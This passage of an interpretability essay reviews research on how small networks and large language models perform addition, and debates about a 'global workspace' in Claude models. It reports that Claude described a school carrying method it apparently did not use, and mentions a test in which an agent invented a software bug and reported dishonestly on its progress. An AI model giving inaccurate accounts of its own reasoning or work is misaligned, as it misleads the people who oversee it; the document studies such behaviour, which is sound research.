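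Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with shuffles of five and six objects, using the same network design, and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every unit responds to cosets, which are sets of shuffles that share a simple property. For example, the shuffles that take an even number of swaps form one coset, and those that take an odd number form another. Combining two even shuffles or two odd ones gives an even shuffle, and combining one of each gives an odd shuffle.

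Suppose a unit receives +1 from the left-hand shuffle if it is even and −1 if it is odd, and receives −1 from the right-hand shuffle if it is even and +1 if it is odd. The sum is 2 if the left shuffle is even and the right one is odd, and in every other case the unit stays at zero, so the unit is active only when the combined shuffle is odd. A second unit with the signs reversed detects an odd left shuffle paired with an even right one. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two units for this purpose.

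Other units test whether a particular object ends up in a particular place. The first shuffle moves the object to one of five intermediate places, and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on the place. The second shuffle moves an object from one of those places to the final one, and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The two contributions cancel when the intermediate places match, and only then. So an active unit rules out one place for one object, and 25 such tests are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles.

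Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions based on Geiger and others' work on causal abstraction. The few separate levels of activity are also good evidence for cosets, since matrix multiplication would not obviously produce those levels. But the two accounts are mathematically related. Some of the simplest patterns in the matrix analysis also depend only on where a few objects end up, so a unit that tracks one object could look like evidence for either account. That may be how two teams found different algorithms in the same kind of network, even though they could inspect every weight.

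### An approximate remainder theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the clock, the pizza and the coset circuits are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to find a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the choice to a coset of evenly spaced numbers (3, 10, 17 and so on), the second narrows it to another coset, and only 10 is in both.

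The theorem does not directly help with a prime modulus such as 113, which has no smaller factors. But a frequency can do something similar. If the modulus were 112, frequency 14 would give the same angle to all numbers that are 8 apart, sorting them by their remainder after division by 8. With a modulus of 113, numbers 8 apart get nearly the same angle, which is why frequency 14 gave such a high score to an answer that was wrong by 8. McCracken and colleagues call a run of such numbers, such as *c* − 8, *c*, *c* + 8 and *c* + 16, an approximate coset.

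In the abstract algorithm, the network uses a handful of frequencies. At each frequency, its units become active for different approximate cosets that contain the answer. Adding their outputs gives the right answer the highest score, because it is in all of those sets and a wrong answer is usually missing from some of them. Networks can differ in how their units come to respond this way.

The paper also calculates how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network with modulus *n* uses *m* frequencies chosen at random. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer will score more than δ*m* below the right one if

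*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For *n* = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. Squaring the modulus only doubles this to 7.7. The five networks that Nanda's team analysed had three to five frequencies, which is close to the estimate for *n* = 113, although other choices of ρ and δ would give different estimates.

To test the idea, McCracken and colleagues trained clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks without attention, with one to four layers and many training settings. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as they had predicted. When they replaced the first-layer units with fitted waves, accuracy usually stayed at 100%. In the later layers of transformers, they needed a second kind of wave that depends directly on *a* + *b*. Networks with a modulus of 66, which has several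 factors, tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

A plain network with one middle layer and fixed input codes is an exception to the logarithmic rule. It learns every possible frequency (29 for a modulus of 59). Adding a layer, or letting the network learn its own codes for the numbers, reduces this to a few frequencies. The team reports that the reason is unknown.

The coset part of the claim is weaker than it first appears. The team first expected exact cosets, but found that networks often learned only one frequency that fit, along with others that did not. They then widened the definition. They concede in their appendix that every unit following a wave satisfies the main theorem about approximate cosets. The definition also allows a run long enough to include every number. So once we know that the units follow waves, learning that they respond to approximate cosets adds little.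 The number of frequencies and the preference for exact cosets are better evidence, because they could have turned out differently.

### Does the clock occur at all?

In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that networks classed as clocks and pizzas share one representation, and that the clock does not occur naturally. All five researchers behind the first paper also worked on this one, so it is not independent support.

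They looked at what first-layer units receive before those units set negative values to zero. For one frequency, each unit receives roughly

cos(2π*ka*/*p* + φ) + cos(2π*kb*/*p* + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal in every unit, the whole group of units carries only the midpoint of the two numbers on the circle, as in a pizza. If the shifts are unrelated, the group carries both positions separately, and the possible states form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

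In one of the networks that Zhong's team published as a clock, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the pizza's disc. The units were also most active when *a* and *b* were close together, as in a pizza. Across hundreds of trained networks, the shifts had nearly the same distributions with constant and normal attention. Only plain networks that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus.

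The original analysis by Nanda and colleagues contains a hint of this. Only two of their network's four attention heads (parts of the attention layer that work in parallel) computed products, each at one frequency. The other two only made the inputs stronger. At the remaining three frequencies, the products presumably came from the layer of units, which is closer to how the pizza algorithm works.

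But the two networks that Zhong and colleagues measured did behave differently, with distance irrelevance of 0.17 and 0.85. Networks with similar first layers can still differ in this way, because later weights could make up for weak activity when the numbers are far apart. Perhaps no network is a pure clock, but normal attention may make some behave more like one.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count the torus as the same kind of representation, because flattening it in a certain way gives the disc. This is correct, but the torus is just the two inputs on separate circles. Any network that keeps both numbers in circular form has it, so finding it is little evidence of how the network then adds them.

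### A finding or a coarser description?

Part of this disagreement is about what "algorithm" means. Nanda's and Zhong's teams used it for the steps at a single frequency, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network. In the second sense, it doesn't matter whether a network multiplies or averages. McCracken and colleagues place their algorithm at the top of Marr's three levels, which is odd, because that level concerns what a system computes, and all networks that add correctly compute the same thing. It fits better in the middle level, as a loosely specified procedure.

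Leaving out detail always makes two systems look more alike, but the coarser description here could still be false. A network that memorised all 12,769 sums would give the same answers, but there would be no reason to expect it to use a few frequencies or to fail when someone removed them. "Networks add by combining a few waves" is therefore a finding about the networks researchers have examined, and it holds for both clocks and pizzas. The claim that all of these networks respond to approximate cosets follows mostly from the definition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns more generally that convenient singular terms such as "the addition circuit" conceal something important.

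The coarser description also supports fewer predictions. Someone who knew only that a network combines waves could predict that removing an important frequency would hurt its performance, but not that a damaged pizza network would fail on pairs of numbers a certain distance apart. That failure depends on how the network combines the two angles.

Sometimes two algorithms that look different turn out to be the same without any loss of detail. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) studied networks that multiply with a modulus. Earlier researchers had reported that these networks, unlike networks that add, use all frequencies with no clear pattern. Nguyen argues that the difference comes only from how researchers had labelled the numbers. With a modulus of 5, for example, the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ leave remainders of 1, 2, 4 and 3. To multiply 3 by 4, one can add their exponents, 3 and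 2, and keep the remainder after dividing by 4, which is 1. The answer is 2¹ = 2, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. Relabelling each non-zero number by its exponent therefore turns multiplication into addition. Apart from the choice of base, arithmetic fixes the new labels before anyone looks at a network, so the researcher has little room to make two different algorithms look alike.

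## How large language models add numbers

A network trained only on modular addition can use all its weights for that one task. A large language model learns to add while learning to predict all kinds of text, so its weights also serve many other purposes. It also has too many possible inputs and circuits for anyone to check them all. Researchers have therefore studied addition in language models with several partial methods, and their accounts look quite different.

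### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They described the model's activity in terms of features, which are patterns that respond to something a person can usually name, and found two paths running in parallel.

- The rough path estimated the size of the answer. One feature responded to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and it activated another for sums near 92.
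- The exact path found the last digit. One feature responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, and it activated another for sums that end in 5.

Neither path is enough alone. A last digit of 5 allows 85, 95 or 105, and the estimate of 92 is closest to 95.

The exact path works like a memorised table of one-digit sums. The team recorded each feature's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see what it responded to. They then found that the feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6, so the next number was 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36).

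When the team replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the team could work out in advance that the wrong answer would end in 8, as 9 + 9 does. They could not explain how the model detects that a citation requires addition.

### What the replacement model leaves out

One unit in the model often responds to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues found these features by training a second network to imitate the units. The second network uses 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Replacing the units with these features gives what they call a replacement model, which is easier to interpret.

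The imitation is imperfect. For each prompt, the team therefore added error terms to make up the difference:

activity of the original units = activity produced by the features + error

With the errors included, the replacement model matches the original on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the errors, so any step that the features don't capture appears only as an unexplained contribution. The team also copied the attention patterns from the original model and kept them fixed, so the method can show what information attention passed on, but not why the model attended to particular words.

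The researchers then removed weak connections, grouped similar features by hand and labeled each group. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, and they tested it by changing the features' activity in that model. Some of these tests could not fail, because their intervention method held the earlier layers at chosen values. They consider changes in the model's answers, such as the switch to 1998, the most important evidence.

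The researchers estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. The examples therefore show that the model used the two paths for some sums, but not how often it adds this way.

### The method the model describes

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to give 36 + 59 in one word, and then to explain how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method taught in schools. But when the team traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

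They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that training separately shaped its method of adding, which did not need to match those explanations.

The explanation is partly right, since the last digit does come from adding 6 and 9. But the school method uses the carry to get the tens digit, while the model apparently uses its estimate. The evidence for the estimate is stronger than the evidence against a carry, because a carrying step could be hidden in the error terms or among the connections the team removed.

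People can also be wrong about how they reached an answer. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the model's explanation to choice blindness, in which people give reasons for a choice they did not make. The comparison fits an explanation given after the answer. When a model writes out its working first, those steps can be part of the calculation, because the model uses them as input for what it writes next.

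### Heuristics and a helix

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied individual units in four models: GPT-J, Pythia with 6.9 billion weights, and two sizes of Llama 3. They used interventions to find the units that mattered most for arithmetic, and many of these followed narrow heuristics. For example, a unit might respond when one of the numbers lies in a certain range, and then raise the scores of answers that fit. They concluded that a "bag of heuristics", rather than a single algorithm, accounts for most of the models' accuracy, partly because removing the units whose heuristics applied to a particular sum did more damage than removing other important units.

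Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, the same Pythia model and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They looked at how the models store whole numbers and found that they lie roughly on a helix. Each number *a* has one coordinate that grows with its size, and a pair of coordinates

cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*)

for each of four periods *T*, which are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the models' activity with these fitted coordinates to check that the models really used them. They propose that the models add by combining angles, as in the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles are as follows.

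| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

The networks trained on modular addition used frequencies that depended on chance. The periods in large language models suit decimal numbers, presumably because numbers in the training text are written in decimal.

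### Different levels, different errors

These accounts may be compatible. Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia, and the same unit could fit either description. A unit that receives a wave with a period of 10 and is active only near the wave's peak will respond only to numbers with certain last digits. One researcher could list it as a last-digit heuristic and another as part of a circle. A wave with a period of 100 would similarly produce a unit that responds to a range of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do not know exactly how the units combine two helices into one, and the heuristics may be part of the answer.

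The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also fit this picture. On the circle with a period of 10, neighbouring numbers are 36° apart, so a small error does not change the last digit. On the circle with a period of 100, they are only 3.6° apart, so the same error leaves only a rough idea of the size. The short periods could therefore supply the exact path, while the long period and the size coordinate could supply the rough one. This is only a guess, since Claude is a different model.

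Researchers still disagree about whether the heuristics are separate. If they are, damaging one should affect only the sums it applies to, but if they all draw on the same few waves, damaging a wave should affect nearly every sum. The two accounts also suggest different wrong answers to 36 + 59.

| Account | What goes wrong | Likely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| School method | The carry is lost | 85 |
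| Two paths | The estimate is too low or too high | 85 or 105 |
| Two paths | The last digit is wrong | Close to 95, such as 94 or 96 |
| Helix | Only the circle with a period of 10 is lost | Perhaps none |
| Helix | The circles with periods of 5 and 10 are lost | Close to 95 and odd, such as 93 or 97 |
| Separate heuristics | A few units are missing | Errors only in sums that match those units' patterns |

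Losing the circle with a period of 10 might do little harm because the circles with periods of 2 and 5 together still determine the last digit. For example, 5 is the only digit that is both odd and a multiple of 5.

An answer of 85 could come from a lost carry or a low estimate, but the two would produce different errors on other sums. Adding 31 and 42 needs no carry, so the school method should not lose ten there, while a poor estimate could give 63 or 83. The estimate leads to a wrong answer when it is off by more than 5. If its errors followed a bell curve, this would happen in about 1% of sums with a standard deviation of 2 and about 10% with a standard deviation of 3. So a small loss of precision could make a model noticeably worse at adding while leaving nearly every last digit correct.

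### Intermediate results in newer models

Later work on newer Claude models has looked at calculations with several steps. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's activity at a given layer makes it more likely to say, now or later. If *h* is the activity at that layer and *h*′ the activity at the last layer, the lens uses

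*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

over many positions in 1,000 texts. *J* measures how a small change in *h* usually affects *h*′. Multiplying the current activity by *J*, then applying the model's own last step, gives a score for every word or word piece in its vocabulary. The average is important because it picks out what the model is generally disposed to say, not just the effect of *h* in one text.

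Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order. They separated about 71% of the way through the layers, with 42 about eight percentage points behind 21, and 49 was on top only in the last layers. The model did not write down these steps. The team also used activation patching, which copies activity from one run into another, and found that the numbers affected the answer at the same depths.

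The order rules out a model that simply recalls the final answer, but it doesn't show how the model gets from 4 + 17 to 21. A helix, a bag of heuristics or two paths could each produce that result. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who also led the first analysis of modular addition, distinguishes methods that find the variables a model stores from methods that find the algorithm that computes them. The Jacobian lens is of the first kind.

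The lens also works less well for numbers than for many other concepts. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one number word for another inside the model, it often didn't give the answer that the new number should have produced. They suggest that the model may handle small numbers somewhere else, or may store them in a form that does not match single words. The second explanation would make sense if these models also use a helix, since numbers would then share a few waves instead of each having its own direction.

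### Which level to study

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that researchers should work from the top down. Meteorologists study pressure systems and storms without following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI models are complex in the same way. A model whose weights fill a terabyte may have no mechanistic explanation short enough for anyone to understand. They say that years of work on individual units and circuits have produced few practical results. They prefer representation engineering, in which researchers find large-scale patterns of activity that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken these patterns to change the model's behaviour.

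This resembles Lillicrap and Kording's argument that most trained networks cannot be compressed into a readable description. But meteorologists know that pressure and temperature are good variables, and physicists can explain how both arise from molecules. Nobody has a comparable set of variables for language models. A pattern labelled "honesty" might track something else that usually accompanies honest text. A wrong variable can also pass an intervention test, as did the false verb rule that Sutter and colleagues found in a Pythia model.

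Someone who studied only the model's answers to addition problems and its explanations of them would probably have concluded, wrongly, that it carries the 1. Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, and argue that descriptive work in biology came before many of its concepts. On this view, researchers may discover which large-scale variables to use through detailed studies. But the method requires many resources. If it uses 30 million features and gives insight into a quarter of prompts, mostly simple ones, it may become impractical for models that do more complicated work.

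A third position is that looking inside the model is often the wrong way to help its users. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, argue that simplified stand-ins such as features and circuits introduce researchers' own concepts, which readers can mistake for the model's. They imagine a clinic that gives a patient with chest pain one point for an abnormal heart trace, one for a raised blood marker and half a point for being over 65, and subtracts one if there is a clear non-cardiac cause. Patients with at least two points see a heart specialist the same day. A nurse can see that a patient with 1.5 points will qualify if the blood test comes back raised. When the staff ask a chatbot what would change its recommendation, it gives plausible reasons but no fixed relation between any one fact and the result.

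This is a fair test of whether an explanation helps someone act. But people wrote the clinic's score to be easy to explain, so the example shows how to design a system and gives little help with explaining one that already exists. The warning about imported concepts is also less serious where an intervention can prove the researcher wrong. For example, "6 + 9" is a human label, but swapping in the replacement feature changed the year to one ending in 8.

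Other methods have not passed such tests. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model to predict the properties of things, such as what kind of animal a dog is, from a language model's stored values for the words. The prediction score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23 when they replaced the correct categories with random ones, so the score does not show that the values contain this knowledge. They also found that diagrams of attention still looked linguistically sensible after they had shuffled the words' stored values. Claims about large-scale patterns therefore need control experiments as much as claims about circuits do.

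*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) proposes judging methods mainly by whether they help with practical tasks. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had put considerable effort into sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activity into features, but found that simple linear classifiers were better at detecting harmful requests. The best argument for the team's approach is that performance on a task clearly shows researchers when they have fooled themselves. The approach also lets them use whichever level of explanation works, including reading what the model writes.

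However, a high score on a task can be misleading. A classifier might score well by detecting harmful requests from their vocabulary, but fail when someone words them differently. Some basic research also becomes useful only later. Nanda and colleagues allow for exploratory work, but want researchers to check regularly whether it is making progress. This seems sensible for choosing projects, but a method that is useful for one task may still give a false account of how the model works.

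### A workspace of unspoken words

The Jacobian lens is also the basis for a much broader claim about language models. Global workspace theory, an influential account of consciousness, holds that the brain has many specialised processes that mostly work separately. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have developed something with a similar function, but they take no position on whether the models have experiences.

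Their candidate is the J-space, which consists of combinations of a few of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. The main evidence comes from experiments that replace one word with another in this space and leave the rest of the activity alone. For example, a model completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" answered 8. When the team replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6, although neither word appeared in the text.

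| Swap | Share of trials with the expected new answer |
|---|---|
| Hidden middle step in 50 two-step questions | 54% in Haiku 4.5, 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and in Opus 4.5 |
| One concept swapped in 16 types of question | 76 of 192, or 101 of 192 at double strength |
| Only the part of the middle step inside the J-space (90 questions) | 61% |
| Only the part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

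The last three rows show that the part outside the J-space makes up at least 85% of the variation in the model's stored version of the middle step but affects the answer much less than the part inside. Most of its effect passes through the J-space.

Other swaps tested whether the model needs the J-space for everything. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage and a question about it, and the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the words of the question. The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. Changing the line length in the J-space from the forties to the sixties did not change where the model broke the line. But when the team asked for the number of characters, the same change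 moved its answer from 46 to 65. A model can therefore use the same information in two ways, only one of which depends on the J-space.

Removing the ten strongest word directions at each position, across enough layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. It hardly affected results on multiple-choice tests. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, which supports the idea that writing out steps can replace calculations the model would otherwise have to do internally.

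Under the workspace account, a model reasons with the words it is disposed to say, so training it in what to say when interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruption. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction by training Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when asked to pause during a task. They then tested it, without asking for any reflection, on 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score, as judged by another language model, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. On a second test of deception, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing such directions reversed only part of the drop. Supporters of top-down research hope for practical results like these, although these came from measuring the model's internal activity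 in great detail.

### Objections to the workspace

Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the paper, was convinced that the models have a shared store for intermediate results. His team reproduced the main findings in Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights. He was less sure about the more detailed claims. He considered the alternative that "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness, so swapping the country also swaps the capital without a second step. In the Claude models, swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, which counts against this. But both swaps worked about equally well in some of the Qwen prompts he looked at, so the alternative may still be right for some questions.

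He also expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false alarms. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the basic lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single word or word piece, and that it does not show how concepts relate to each other. They also cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. It is already unclear whether recalling simple facts does. Anthropic's summary of the paper says it does not, yet the paper reports that removing the J-space seriously impaired performance on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

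Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory, see many parallels and important differences. In the brain, signals circulate through loops that can keep a thought active, while activity in a transformer passes through each layer once for each new word. Information also enters the human workspace suddenly, in an all-or-nothing way they call ignition. Gurnee and colleagues later added an experiment that mixed the stored values for two countries. Early layers reflected the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through, the activity switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache consider this relevant evidence, but they wanted ignition to be demonstrated more fully. They think that differences in implementation matter little for whether a machine could be conscious, which assumes that a workspace is multiply realizable.

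The neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejects the comparison more firmly. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, he argues that a workspace theory stripped down to what a system can report is scientifically trivial. According to AXR Lab's *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, he also objects that an older, simpler lens already finds much of the same structure, and that the researchers drew the boundaries of the workspace layers after seeing the results. Gurnee and colleagues concede both points.

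Hoel's main objection is a strong argument against calling the J-space a global workspace, because the theory is much easier to satisfy without the loops and separate processors. It is a weaker argument against the experiments. The team chose the word directions for their connection to speech, but that choice did not guarantee that swapping "spider" for "ant" would change the number of legs in the model's answer.
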